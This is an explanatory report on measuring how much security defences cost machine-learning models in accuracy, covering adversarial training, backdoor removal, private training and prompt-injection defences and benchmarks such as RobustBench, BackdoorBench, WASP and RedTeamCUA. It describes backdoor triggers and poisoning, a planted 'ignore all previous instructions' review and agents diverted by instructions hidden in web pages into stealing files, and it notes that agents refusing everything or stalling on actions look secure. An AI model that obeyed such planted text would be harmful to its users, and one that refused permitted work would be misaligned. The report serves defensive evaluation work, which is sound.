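# Measuring the accuracy cost of security defences for machine-learning models

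## What a defence does and how its accuracy cost is expressed

In machine-learning security, a defence is a change to a model, its training or its surroundings that is meant to make an attack fail. Most defences also change what the model does when nobody is attacking it, usually for the worse. For example, an image classifier that has become harder to fool tends to mislabel more ordinary photographs. The accuracy cost of a defence is the size of this drop in accuracy. Testers measure it on ordinary inputs with known answers by subtracting the share the model gets right with the defence from the share it gets right without it.

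Users bear this loss all the time, while attacks may be rare. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences, point out that any drop in ordinary accuracy may be too much if an attack is very unlikely and an error under attack would do little harm. A large drop can be acceptable if attacks are frequent or ruinous. Either judgement requires knowing how large the drop is.

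### Four attacks and the usual defences

One way to attack a finished model is to alter its input, for example by changing an image too slightly for a person to notice but enough that the classifier puts it in the wrong class. Researchers have also caused such errors in the physical world by putting black and white stickers on road signs. The usual defence is adversarial training, in which the developer generates altered examples throughout training and feeds them to the model with their correct labels. This makes the model more resilient but usually less accurate on clean data, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025).

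An attacker inserts a backdoor earlier, during training, by adding a trigger, such as a small patch, to some of the training images and changing their labels to a class of the attacker's choosing. The trained model then assigns any image with the trigger to that class. It still performs well on other images, which *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 183 backdoor defences, lists as one of the attacker's goals. The standard remedy is backdoor removal, in which the defender trains the suspect model further on clean data (fine-tuning), removes some of its neurons (pruning), or does both. These repairs can also damage parts of the network unrelated to the trigger.

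Other attackers are after the training data. By querying a model they try to work out whether a particular person's record was in the training set, which is already a disclosure if the set consists of, for instance, patients with a rare disease. Against this, developers use private training, most often an algorithm called DP-SGD (differentially private stochastic gradient descent). Ordinary training computes a gradient for each example, that is, the direction in which to adjust the model's parameters so as to reduce the error on that example. DP-SGD clips each of these gradients to a maximum size and adds random noise at every step, so that no single record leaves a clear trace. The guarantee has an exact form. Take two training sets D and D′ that differ in one record, a training procedure M, and any set T of possible results. Then

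P[M(D) ∈ T] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ T] + δ,

where δ is a very small allowance for failure. At ε = 1, one person's presence can make a result at most about 2.7 times likelier (leaving δ aside); at ε = 4, about 55 times. A smaller ε takes more noise, and noise costs accuracy. Rao, Hawkins and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers*, report a large accuracy gap between DP-SGD models and non-private ones even at moderate ε. Their own method, which protects the training images but treats the labels as public, gets 88.17% of test images right at ε = 4 and 82.96% at ε = 1 on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes. Each setting of this kind, with its own pair of protection and accuracy, is an operating point of the defence.

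Prompt injection works because a language model reads its instructions and its data as one stretch of text. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (Jia, Shao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that summarises product reviews. One review contains an order to ignore all previous instructions and call the product very bad, and the summary then calls it very bad. Some developers respond by fine-tuning the model to stick to the user's task whatever the data contains. Others put a filter in front of the model to catch contaminated text, and a filter's accuracy cost comes mainly from false alarms. Because people use one language model for many jobs, researchers in this area usually speak of utility, meaning how well a system does the work its users want. Accuracy on ordinary inputs is one measure of utility.

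### Reading a results table

Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary, unattacked test inputs that the model gets right. Robust accuracy is the share it still gets right when an attacker may alter each input within a stated limit. Papers on adversarial training normally report these two figures and little else. The rows below show the most robust model for each of three image datasets, taken from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which compares 186 adversarially trained models with undefended ones.

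| Test images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 75.13% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 78.80% | 62.12% |

In the CIFAR-10 row, the attacker may shift every pixel value by up to 8 steps on a scale of 0 to 255. Out of 10,000 pictures, the model labels 9,360 correctly when they are unaltered and 7,528 correctly when an attacker alters each one. The gap between the columns, about 18 percentage points, is the accuracy lost to the attack despite the defence, not the accuracy cost of the defence itself.

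The price depends on a number that the table lacks, the clean accuracy of an undefended model. The best undefended model in Bunzel's comparison reaches 99.50% on CIFAR-10, which puts the accuracy cost at 5.90 percentage points. The same subtraction gives 20.95 points for the CIFAR-100 row and 12.20 for ImageNet. Bunzel makes the point with a hypothetical model at 84%: from that figure alone, a buyer cannot tell a 2-point sacrifice from a 10-point one. (Bunzel subtracts in the other direction, so the losses there carry a minus sign. Here a positive cost is a loss, and a negative one means that the defended model scored higher.)

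Tables on backdoors and prompt injection usually replace robust accuracy with the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's aim, so lower is better. BackdoorBench, a benchmark for backdoor removal, scores a defence by the remaining attack success rate and the loss of clean accuracy, and also combines the two into a single rating. In *TARE*, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) tested BackdoorBench's defences against a simple patch trigger. Plain fine-tuning left an attack success rate of 1.5% and reduced clean accuracy by 1.01 points, while NAD, a removal method based on distillation, left 1.4% and reduced clean accuracy by 2.10 points. Because the two protect about equally well, the choice between them depends on accuracy. For both, the undefended baseline is the poisoned model before repair.

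Clean accuracy can be measured more reliably than robust accuracy. It is an average, so testers can estimate it well by counting errors on a large enough sample. Robust accuracy describes the worst case, and nobody can try every permitted alteration, so testers run the strongest attacks they have. The result is an upper bound that a better attack may lower. For this reason, Carlini and colleagues insist on adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence being tested.

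### Percentage points, relative loss and added errors

Suppose a defence lowers a model's clean accuracy from 95% to 93%. The loss is 2 percentage points, or about 2.1% of the original accuracy. The model also makes 40% more errors, because its error rate rises from 5% to 7%. All three figures are correct, so an author can make the loss look smaller or larger by choosing which one to report.

If *a* is the clean accuracy of the undefended baseline and *b* is that of the defended model, both as fractions, then the loss in points is 100(*a* − *b*), the relative loss is (*a* − *b*)/*a*, and the share of added errors is (*a* − *b*)/(1 − *a*). The loss in points is the net number of extra errors per hundred inputs. The relative loss is the fraction of correct outputs lost, which is the natural measure when each correct output has value, such as a correctly sorted parcel. The share of added errors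 matters most to whoever has to deal with the mistakes. If it is 40%, a team that reviews every misclassified scan will have 40% more scans to review.

How far these figures diverge depends on where the model started. The drop is 2 points in every row here.

| Clean accuracy | Relative loss | Added errors |
|---|---|---|
| 99% to 97% | 2.0% | 200% |
| 95% to 93% | 2.1% | 40% |
| 60% to 58% | 3.3% | 5% |

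For a very accurate model, a small loss in points can therefore mean many more errors. The CIFAR-10 model above is 5.90 points less accurate than the best undefended one, and its error rate is nearly thirteen times as high (6.4% against 0.5%). For a weak model, the same loss in points is a larger share of its accuracy. A "2% drop" from 60% is also ambiguous, because it could mean a fall to 58% (two points) or to 58.8% (2% of 60%).

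Another drawback of ratios is that they change with the direction of the comparison. Rao and colleagues state their main result on CIFAR-10 as a 45.31% reduction in classification error. At ε = 4, their method reaches 88.17% accuracy, compared with 78.37% for an earlier private method. The difference is 9.80 points, or 12.5% more correct answers. Measured in the other direction, the earlier method makes 83% more errors than the new one. None of these numbers is an accuracy cost, because both models are private and the comparison has no undefended baseline.

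Percentage points are the safest default, mainly because they do not depend on which model's accuracy is used as the denominator. Reporting both models' accuracies is better still, since a reader can calculate the other figures from them.

### Other costs, and the choices behind a reported drop

Defences also take time, memory and computing power. Vassilev and colleagues note that adversarial training needs a lot of computing because the developer has to generate fresh attacks throughout training. Clipping each example's gradient separately also slows private training. Abad and colleagues found that papers on backdoor defences rarely report running time, and they recommend comparing running times with and without each defence on identical hardware. Their own 2,798 successful experiments took more than 170 days of computing. This report focuses on accuracy cost and discusses these other demands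 only where they change a comparison, for instance where one method loses less accuracy only because it used far more computing.

A defence's accuracy cost depends on choices, such as the baseline and the dataset, that a statement like "the defence costs two points" leaves out. For the 98 CIFAR-10 models that face the 8-step attacker, Bunzel finds an average cost of 12.01 points against the best undefended model, but 7.59 against undefended models of the same or a similar architecture (the design of the network). The dataset matters at least as much. With baselines again matched by architecture, the average cost on CIFAR-100 is 17.47 points.

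Experimental settings can change the accuracy cost by more than the difference between rival methods. Xu and colleagues applied fine-pruning, which removes backdoors by combining pruning with fine-tuning, to a model with no backdoor. Accuracy fell by 3.79 points when the defender had 1% of the clean data and by 0.28 points with all of it. The model's architecture also affects the accuracy cost. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Abad and colleagues found that convolutional networks, the older design for images, kept high clean accuracy after defence, while many of the same defences cut it markedly on a vision transformer.

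The same drop in accuracy is stronger evidence on a larger test set. A two-point drop is 200 images out of 10,000, but only two prompts out of 100, which chance could easily produce. The task matters most for language models, which have no single accuracy score. Jia and colleagues score multiple-choice questions by accuracy, summaries by word overlap with a reference text, and grammar correction by another measure. A defence that leaves one of these scores intact may still lower the others.

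## Five views on how the cost should be measured

To measure an accuracy cost, a tester has to choose what to compare, and researchers make this choice differently. Five views account for most of the differences. They are priorities more than rival schools, and many papers follow two or three at once. They conflict mainly when a team cannot run every test, or when two of them lead to opposite conclusions about the same defence.

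### Attack evaluation comes first

Carlini and colleagues argue that researchers should establish whether a defence works before debating how much accuracy it loses, because a defence that attackers can bypass reduces accuracy for no benefit. They call the attack evaluation the most important section of any paper that proposes a defence, and they note that other researchers soon refuted most of the papers that proposed defences against altered inputs.

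The record is poor partly because a single successful attack refutes a defence. Running well-known attacks at their usual settings is weak evidence of security, since their designers tuned them against older defences. They may fail against a new one for reasons unrelated to security. The standard example is gradient masking. Many attacks compute a gradient to work out how to change an image so that the model's error grows. Some defences flatten or scramble this gradient so that the attack can't use it. Images that fool the model still exist, and an attacker can find them in other ways, such as by querying the model and observing its answers.

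This is why Carlini and colleagues insist on testing defences against adaptive attacks. They follow the cryptographic rule that a defender should not rely on keeping the method secret, and they consider a test against attacks that ignore the defence "of very limited utility".

This view is about the order of work and where most of the effort should go, but papers are still expected to report clean accuracy. Their checklist counts leaving it out among the severe flaws, which can invalidate a paper's claims. For defences that refuse suspicious inputs, they also recommend a curve showing how clean accuracy falls as the refusal threshold changes.

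### Shared leaderboards

Another group of researchers thinks the main obstacle is that each paper uses a different test. In *BackdoorBench*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue that varied settings and the difficulty of reproducing earlier methods lead to unfair comparisons and sometimes false conclusions. Abad and colleagues similarly argue that practitioners can hardly tell from current evaluations which backdoor defence to deploy. The remedy is to fix the data, attacks and metrics in advance and use them to test every method.

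*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) publicly ranks models on altered images from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Every model in a ranking faces the same limit on the attacker, who can change each pixel value by up to 8 steps on the two CIFAR sets and 4 on ImageNet. A second CIFAR-10 ranking instead limits the overall size of the change. The organisers run the test themselves with a package called AutoAttack. It runs four attacks in sequence, each only on the images where the earlier ones failed. The first three use gradients, while the last, Square Attack, only queries the model. AutoAttack needs no tuning, so nobody can make a model look robust by choosing poor attack settings.

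This works only for models that standard attacks can test properly, and the entry rules restrict the rankings to those. A model must

- have gradients that are in general not zero,
- give the same output every time for the same input, and
- classify an image without running an optimisation procedure on it first.

Defences that break these rules often stop the usual attacks without making the model much more robust, and testing each one would need its own attack. Croce and colleagues accept that this may bias the rankings, but they would rather have a reliable test than admit every kind of defence. Entrants must also have a public paper and share the trained model with the organisers, though they need not make the model public. Entrants who don't share it can get a temporary place marked as unverified, which the organisers may later withdraw.

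AutoAttack also warns that a result may be unreliable if Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond the gradient attacks. Square Attack uses less information about the model than they do, so it should add little. Croce and colleagues added this warning after testing a model with a published robust accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack reduced this to 18.50%, and restarting Square Attack 30 times from random points reduced it to 7.40%.

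The leaderboard view and the attack-first view disagree about the need for adaptive attacks. In the RobustBench documentation, Croce and colleagues argue that testers can usually estimate robustness accurately without adaptive attacks if they restrict the kinds of models they test. Adaptive attacks take a lot of time, and by definition nobody can standardise them. The organisers still welcome them as a supplement, and these attacks can change the ranking. On RobustBench's CIFAR-100 board, a model called MeanSparse has the highest robust accuracy under AutoAttack, at 44.78%. A gradient attack modified to get past components that obstruct gradients lowered this to 42.25%, which puts MeanSparse second.

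BackdoorBench applies the same idea to backdoors on a larger scale. Wu and colleagues ran 12 attacks against 16 defences on four datasets and four architectures, with the attacker poisoning between 0.1% and 10% of the training images. Including some runs with no defence, this gave 11,492 pairs of attack and defence. They trained every model with a basic recipe and left out methods with too many settings to reproduce reliably.

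### Change only the defence

A leaderboard fixes the test but not how people train the models. The top model on the CIFAR-100 board used 50 million additional synthetic images, and the boards mark models trained on extra real data because such data raises both clean and robust accuracy. The difference in accuracy between such a model and an ordinary one therefore combines the effects of the defence, the data and the network, and a large enough dataset could hide the accuracy lost to the defence.

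The approach from experimental science is a controlled comparison, in which the tester trains two models with the same architecture, data, schedule and random seed, applies the defence to one, and attributes the difference in accuracy to the defence. Bunzel partly follows this approach, matching architectures but using accuracies from separate published training runs.

Measuring the cost of backdoor removal takes one more step, because comparing the same model before and after repair isolates the defence but starts from a model that the attack has shaped. Xu and colleagues therefore apply the same repair to a twin, which must differ from the poisoned model only in having been trained without the poison. The trigger must also work on the twin less than 5% of the time. They call the accuracy that the twin loses in repair the tare, after the container weight that a scale subtracts. They report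 the tare next to the usual cost but do not subtract it, because the difference would mix the effect of removing the backdoor with the gap between the two models before repair.

This approach measures the defence's causal effect on accuracy, and the result does not depend on which other models exist. However, it requires training a second, undefended model for every defended one. Using the same recipe for both can also bias the comparison. Private training, for example, works much better with data augmentation and batch sizes chosen for it, so a tester who uses the ordinary recipe measures the accuracy cost of a system that a competent developer would not build.

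### The best rival at equal protection

Once someone has decided to defend a model, the useful comparison is with the best alternative defence. A method that lowers accuracy by 3 points is a poor choice if another gives the same protection with a loss of 1 point, but a good choice if the next best loses 6. For the comparison to be fair, both methods should be well tuned and protect equally well. If one protects less, it will usually show a smaller loss of accuracy.

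Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) make this case for private training in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*. They studied five defences that have no mathematical privacy guarantee, which developers adopt because they expect higher accuracy than DP-SGD allows. These defences reach at least 88% accuracy on CIFAR-10. But the original evaluations used an older form of DP-SGD with a lot of noise as the baseline, and none compared its defence with a DP-SGD model above 80%.

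Aerni and colleagues propose comparing each defence with a stronger DP-SGD baseline. The tester applies current improvements to DP-SGD and reduces the noise until the model is about as accurate as one trained with the other defence. Of the settings that reach this accuracy, the tester picks the one that best resists real attacks. For very high accuracy, ε can exceed 100 million, which makes the formal guarantee meaningless. Aerni and colleagues consider the comparison fair because the competing defences offer no guarantee either.

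Aerni and colleagues compare how much protection defences give at the same level of accuracy, mainly because nobody is likely to deploy a defence that ruins the model. This reverses the equal-protection view, which compares accuracy at the same level of protection. Both approaches need a trustworthy measure of protection, which is also a concern of the attack-first view. If the attack is too weak against one defence, two defences can appear equally secure when they are not. Aerni and colleagues therefore adapt the attack to each defence and measure leakage on the most vulnerable records instead of averaging over the whole dataset.

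### Cost as users meet it

All the comparisons so far can be made using only benchmark data, but people who deploy models care about what happens to the work they use the model for. Bunzel writes that lower accuracy leads to more misclassifications, a worse experience for users and possibly lost revenue. A small loss of accuracy may be acceptable in return for protection against a possible attack, while a large one can make the model unusable.

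Where the line falls depends on the application. Carlini and colleagues note that some systems may refuse noisy inputs while others must still classify them, so the same refusal can be harmless in one product and a failure in another. The size of the loss can depend on the application as well. The RobustBench documentation includes a small test on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with heavy artificial fog:

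| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy in fog |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 74.4% |
| Robust model 1 (Engstrom) | 87.03% | 38.8% |
| Robust model 2 (Rice) | 85.34% | 22.0% |
| Robust model 3 (Carmon) | 89.69% | 31.1% |

The robust models are 5 to 9.5 points behind on clean images and 35 to 53 points behind in fog. Fog is an unfavourable case, and Croce and colleagues add that adversarial training helps on average across all the kinds of corruption in that collection. But the clean test set would badly understate the loss for a camera on a foggy coast.

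Some costs do not appear in accuracy. A program that hands uncertain cases to a person relies on the model's confidence scores. Croce and colleagues found that most of the robust models they examined were underconfident. The gap between confidence and actual accuracy averaged 21%, compared with 4% for the ordinary model. A standard correction reduces the difference but does not remove it.

Proponents therefore recommend testing on the inputs, and counting the failures, that matter to the system's users. For a language model that summarises product reviews, this means testing on real reviews and counting it as a failure when a filter's false alarm blocks a summary. The drawback is that such tests are often private and change with the product, so other teams cannot repeat them, which is the problem the leaderboards were meant to fix.

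### Trade-off curves and dominance

A tester can draw a defence's trade-off curve by plotting accuracy cost against attack success for each operating point.

One method dominates another if it is at least as accurate and at least as secure, and better on at least one of the two. A buyer who cares only about accuracy and security can then reject the dominated method without deciding how much accuracy a unit of security is worth.

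Suppose two defences have the following operating points.

| Defence | Accuracy cost (points) | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| A, weak setting | 1 | 20% |
| A, medium setting | 3 | 8% |
| A, strong setting | 6 | 2% |
| B | 2 | 12% |

No row in the table is better than another on both measures, because lower attack success always comes with a larger loss of accuracy. An author can also make either method look better by choosing which setting of A to compare with B. B loses 4 points less accuracy than A's strong setting but 1 point more than its weak setting.

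A fair comparison needs a common level of protection. B stands at 12%, where A has no measurement, so the tester draws a straight line between A's two nearest points. Going from 20% to 8% costs A another 2 points, and 12% lies two thirds of the way along:

1 + (20 − 12)/(20 − 8) × (3 − 1) ≈ 2.3 points.

At 12% attack success, B loses about 0.3 points less accuracy than A. At a loss of 2 points, A's line gives an attack success rate of 14%, compared with 12% for B, so B also protects slightly better for the same loss. These results don't show which defence is better at other attack success rates. B has no operating point at 8% or 2%, and it may be unable to reach those rates however much accuracy it gives up.

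The straight line is an assumption, but not an arbitrary one, because a developer could reach the point on it by sending a random third of inputs to the weak version of A and the rest to the medium version. The average accuracy cost and attack success rate would then match the line, at least for a single attempt. An attacker who can try repeatedly will eventually reach the weak version. A real intermediate setting of A could lie above or below the line, so measuring it is better.

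Dominance can rule out nearly every model on a real leaderboard. The RobustBench documentation lists 76 CIFAR-10 models under the 8-step attacker, and only three of them are not dominated by another model. The most robust, by Bartoldson and colleagues, has 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy, and it dominates, for example, a model by Peng and colleagues with 93.27% and 71.07%. The second undominated model, MixedNUTS, mixes the outputs of a robust and a non-robust classifier and reaches 95.19% and 69.71%. The third has 95.23% and 68.06%, which puts it ahead of MixedNUTS on clean accuracy by 0.04 points, or four images in 10,000.

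Dominance also depends on how strong the attacks are. Under AutoAttack alone, the CIFAR-10 version of MeanSparse has the highest robust accuracy, 75.28%, so no model dominates it. The documentation lists the lowest robust accuracy under any known attack, which for MeanSparse is 73.10%, with 93.60% clean accuracy. The model by Bartoldson and colleagues has higher robust and clean accuracy than this, so it dominates MeanSparse.

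### A single score

Dominance leaves some pairs of methods unranked. For a full ranking, someone has to decide how to trade security against accuracy, and BackdoorBench does so with the defence effectiveness rating (DER). Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, introduced it:

DER = ½ [max(0, fall in attack success) − max(0, fall in clean accuracy) + 1].

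The falls in accuracy and attack success are both fractions between 0 and 1, measured from the poisoned model before repair. A perfect repair of a backdoor that always worked scores 1, doing nothing scores 0.5, and a defence that destroys all accuracy but leaves the attack untouched scores 0. The max(0, ·) terms treat any rise as no change. Zhu and colleagues included them because rises in either quantity are rare after a defence, but Xu and colleagues point out that the terms also hide negative costs, where a defence improves accuracy.

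The first two rows below are hypothetical. The other two come from Zhu and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10. ABL is a defence that trains a new model on the poisoned data while making it unlearn suspicious examples. The SIG attack uses a wave pattern as its trigger, and the Blended attack uses a faint second image.

| Defence | Attack success | Clean accuracy | DER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 100% → 100% | 93% → 93% | 0.500 |
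| Always answer with one harmless class | 100% → 0% | 93% → 10% | 0.585 |
| ABL against SIG | 97.87% → 0% | 84.49% → 48.06% | 0.807 |
| Fine-tuning against Blended | 97.71% → 82.22% | 93.44% → 92.48% | 0.573 |

A classifier that ignores its input scores better than no defence, and slightly better than fine-tuning does against Blended. ABL scores 0.807 even though its model misclassifies more than half of all ordinary images.

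There is still a reasonable case for a single score. One setting of BackdoorBench has 192 combinations of 12 attacks and 16 defences, and a reader can take in 192 colours on a map much more easily than 192 pairs of numbers. A formula fixed in advance also stops authors from emphasising whichever quantity favours their new method. Anyone who picks a defence has to trade one quantity against the other, and a formula makes that trade explicit.

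The trouble is that one formula makes the same trade for everyone. DER counts a point of attack success exactly as much as a point of accuracy. To see what this implies, suppose that a share *q* of inputs carries the trigger and that one successful attack does as much harm as *h* ordinary errors. The expected harm per input is then roughly

(1 − *q*) × (error rate on ordinary inputs) + *q* × *h* × (attack success rate).

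The two rates have equal weight only if *qh* = 1 − *q*. If one input in a hundred carries the trigger, equal weighting requires a successful attack to be 99 times as harmful as an ordinary mistake. That ratio may be about right for a face-recognition door lock and far too high for a photo album. Bunzel declines to combine clean and robust accuracy for a related reason, calling the trade-off "inherently two-dimensional".

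DER also depends on how often the attack succeeded before the repair. In Zhu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, one attack succeeds only 74.42% of the time without repair, so even a perfect defence against it cannot score above 0.872. Averages over different attacks therefore reflect both the quality of the defence and the strength of the attacks.

A better formula can fix some of this. Wu and colleagues also propose the robust improvement rate, which replaces the fall in attack success with the rise in the share of triggered images that the model assigns to their true class. The classifier that always gives the same answer gets about one in nine of these right (leaving out images that already belong to the attacker's class), so its score drops to about 0.14, far below the 0.5 for doing nothing. But the formula still weights its two parts equally. A single score is useful for scanning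 a large grid, as long as the two numbers behind it appear as well, but it is a poor basis for choosing a defence.

### Where the views part

MixedNUTS is a convenient test of how much these choices matter. Its clean accuracy is 0.41 points higher than that of the one ordinarily trained model on the same list, so by that comparison its accuracy cost is negative. Against the best undefended model in Bunzel's comparison, it loses a little over 4 points. A supporter of controlled contrasts would accept neither figure, because the networks and the training data differ. The five views leave these questions open:

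- How far can attack results alone decide whether a defence is worth having, and when is a standard attack enough?
- Which undefended model should the tester subtract from: the best available, one with the same architecture, or a twin trained by the same recipe?
- Should competing methods share one set of settings, or should each run at its best?
- Does a cost measured on a fixed benchmark hold for other data and other architectures?
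- How large must a difference be before it counts, given that four images can keep a model undominated?
- What belongs in the measurement when the system writes answers or carries out tasks, and can fail by refusing, raising a false alarm or stopping halfway?

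## Can a defence be judged by attack results alone?

A classifier that gives the same answer to every input is immune to many attacks. No change to an image can alter its answer, and a backdoor trigger does nothing unless the fixed answer happens to be the attacker's class. Such a model also meets the formal definition of private training with ε = 0 and δ = 0, the best possible values, because it doesn't depend on anyone's data. A chatbot that refuses every request is similarly hard to hijack. *WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of prompt injection against AI agents that operate websites, notes that an agent can get perfect security by ignoring its user and stopping immediately.

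A classifier that gives every input the same label is useless, yet it would top any ranking by attack success rate. A low rate can mean that the model resists the attack or that it no longer does anything useful. Adaptive attacks don't separate the two cases, because even the best possible attack can't change this classifier's output.

Robust accuracy is a safer measure. The attacker can always leave an input unaltered, so robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a constant classifier scores only 10% on both. A model with 75% robust accuracy must get at least 75% of ordinary images right, but the accuracy cost is still unknown, since its clean accuracy could be 76% or 96%.

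Testers who judge a defence by attack results alone have a partial safeguard against being misled. Carlini and colleagues ask testers to keep enlarging the permitted alteration until the attack succeeds every time. The attack will never succeed against a classifier that gives every input the same label, which should make a tester suspicious. This check suits altered images but not injected instructions, which have no size that a tester could increase in the same way.

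Milder versions of the problem occur in real experiments. Abad and colleagues tested a backdoor defence called AIBD on CIFAR-100. When the attacker had poisoned 0.5% or 1% of the training images, the defence reduced the attack success rate to at most 0.1%, but clean accuracy was about 3%, compared with 1% for random guessing. They also ran 13 defences on data with no poison. Attack success was below 1% every time, as expected, while clean accuracy ranged from 3.6% to 82.4%.

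A model with very low accuracy can still be vulnerable to attack. With a defence called Metasift, clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 was between 9% and 13%, yet attack success reached 68.3% at the highest poisoning rate. Attack success, whether high or low, is therefore a poor guide to accuracy.

### What papers on backdoor defences report

Abad and colleagues recorded which tests the 183 papers in their survey include. The approximate shares are:

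| Where the paper appeared | Attack success | Clean accuracy | Adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI conferences | 65% | 48% | 55% |
| Security conferences | 80% | 39% | 67% |

At the security conferences, more papers consider an adaptive attacker than report clean accuracy, although Carlini and colleagues ask for both.

Some papers have a good reason to omit clean accuracy. Many backdoor defences only detect poisoned data or suspicious models, and papers on them may report false positive rates instead. The survey doesn't separate these papers from those that left accuracy out without such a reason, so the 39% figure probably makes reporting look somewhat worse than it is.

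Most of the papers also don't discuss what the defence does to a model that has no backdoor, although the share that do has grown over the years. This gap is harder to excuse, because a company that repairs every model it downloads will mostly be repairing clean ones if backdoors are rare. The defence has no benefit for those models, and its main effect is to make them less accurate.

### A stability score that favours collapsed models

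Summary scores built from attack results have the same weakness. Abad and colleagues wanted to know whether a defence works equally well on different datasets, so they introduced the Mean Absolute Difference Score (MADS). Take one experiment, meaning a fixed attack and fixed settings, and run it on *n* datasets. If the attack success rates are *s*₁ to *s*ₙ and their mean is *m*, the score for this experiment is

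(|*s*₁ − *m*| + … + |*s*ₙ − *m*|) / *n*.

MADS is the average distance of each experiment's attack success rate from the mean, so a lower value means more consistent results. Suppose a decent defence leaves attack success rates of 2%, 5% and 20% on three datasets. The mean is 9% and the score is (7 + 4 + 11)/3, or about 7.3 points. A defence that destroys the model each time, leaving 0% on all three, gets a perfect score of 0, and so does one that does nothing and leaves 90% on all three.

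In the experiments, TR, I-BAU and PDB had MADS scores close to zero. TR and I-BAU reduced clean accuracy on ImageNet to almost nothing, and Abad and colleagues list PDB among the methods that did not finish there within ten hours. Someone choosing by MADS alone would pick one of these three methods, all unusable on the largest dataset. Abad and colleagues found this by checking clean accuracy as well. They offer MADS only as a measure of consistency, and it is a valid one, but consistency is useful only if the defence works.

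### Agents too weak to carry out the attack

A language-model agent can have a low attack success rate because it is bad at completing tasks, not because a defence is working. The attacker needs the agent to do something, such as change an account's email address or upload a private file, and the attack fails if the agent makes a mistake along the way.

WASP was built to expose this. Evtimov and colleagues planted instructions in posts and comments on copies of two websites, a forum and a software-development platform, and gave each agent 84 test tasks. They used a language model to judge whether the agent had started to follow the planted instruction, and fixed rules to check whether the attacker's goal was achieved in the end. Four of the results show how far apart the two measures can be:

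| Agent | Diverted | Attack completed | User's task completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, no added defence | 34.5% | 2.4% | 75.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, instruction hierarchy | 53.6% | 0.0% | 29.8% |
| GPT-4o, warning in the prompt | 16.7% | 0.0% | 86.9% |
| o1, instruction hierarchy | 85.7% | 16.7% | 70.2% |

Instruction hierarchy trains a model to give text from web pages the lowest priority. The two agents in the middle of the table have the same perfect attack result, since neither completed the attacker's task. But one usually ignored the planted text and did its job, while the other followed the text more than half the time and usually failed to finish the user's task. The two GPT-4o-mini agents also used different software to operate the browser, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the instruction hierarchy.

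Evtimov and colleagues manually reviewed the actions of one GPT-4o agent. In nearly half the cases, its first action after reading the planted text helped the attacker, but it then often became confused and clicked on irrelevant things instead of finishing the attack. They call this "security through incompetence". The more capable o1 completed more attacks.

*RedTeamCUA* (Liao, Jones and colleagues, 2025), a study of agents that control a whole desktop computer, provides the best evidence that attacks can fail because the agent is unable to carry them out. It compared how often agents attempted the attacker's task with how often they succeeded, over 864 test cases. GPT-4o attempted 92.5% and succeeded in 66.2%. The gap was widest for attacks that steal a file. On the forum site, no agent completed such a theft, although GPT-4o tried in 88% of cases. On a chat platform, where sending a file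 is easier, GPT-4o tried every time and succeeded in 30% of cases. The 0% success rate on the forum was therefore largely due to the difficulty of uploading a file there.

Liao and colleagues also took 50 cases in which attacks had succeeded especially often and varied only where the agent started. When an agent based on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet started on the page with the planted text, the attack succeeded in all 50 cases. When the agent had to find the page itself, the attack succeeded in 25. In 15 of the 25 failures, the agent never reached the page, and in 7 it tried to carry out the attack but couldn't finish. It ignored the planted text in only 3.

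Attacks on a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, also succeeded in 50% of these cases, but for a different reason. The model reached the planted text every time, and it recognised the attack in all 25 cases where the attack failed. Only protection that comes from recognising attacks is likely to last as agents improve. Claude Opus 4.5 was better at using a computer than the 3.7 model but rarely spotted the attack, and attacks on it succeeded 83% of the time.

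Incompetence does not explain every low attack success rate. In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models on longer command-line tasks and found that the weakest were not the safest. Llama-3.2-3B completed only 17.5% of its tasks without an attack, yet it had the third-highest attack success rate, 29.9%. GPT-5.4 completed 92.5% and had an attack success rate of 12.6%. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), a report on a public hacking competition, likewise found that robustness depended more on a model's family and training than on its general ability. An agent needs little skill to carry out a simple attack, so how much incompetence protects it depends on what the attacker wants it to do.

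Besides inability, a low attack success rate can reflect runs that ended early or a model's reluctance to act. Nguyen and colleagues warn against reading the lowest rate in their main comparison, 3.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, as robustness, because it came from runs that hit a spending limit and ended early. *Render Before Reading* (2026) proposes showing untrusted text to the model as an image. In its experiments, no attacks succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 under the default prompt, but the model often put off financial actions when the request left out details. The experimenters changed the prompt to tell the agent that it had enough information to act.

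Testers can check for most of this. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) reports a 0% attack success rate for a small Llama model with no defence. It also reports that the model reached the planted text in 41 of 43 attacks and completed the user's task 72% of the time. Together, these figures are good evidence that the model ignored these particular attacks.

It also matters whether the attack works without the defence. *Prismata* (2026) describes a defence for web agents. One of its tests used an attack from WASP that succeeded only once against the undefended agent. The defence blocked that one success, which is very weak evidence that it helps.

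### Two floors for a useful defence

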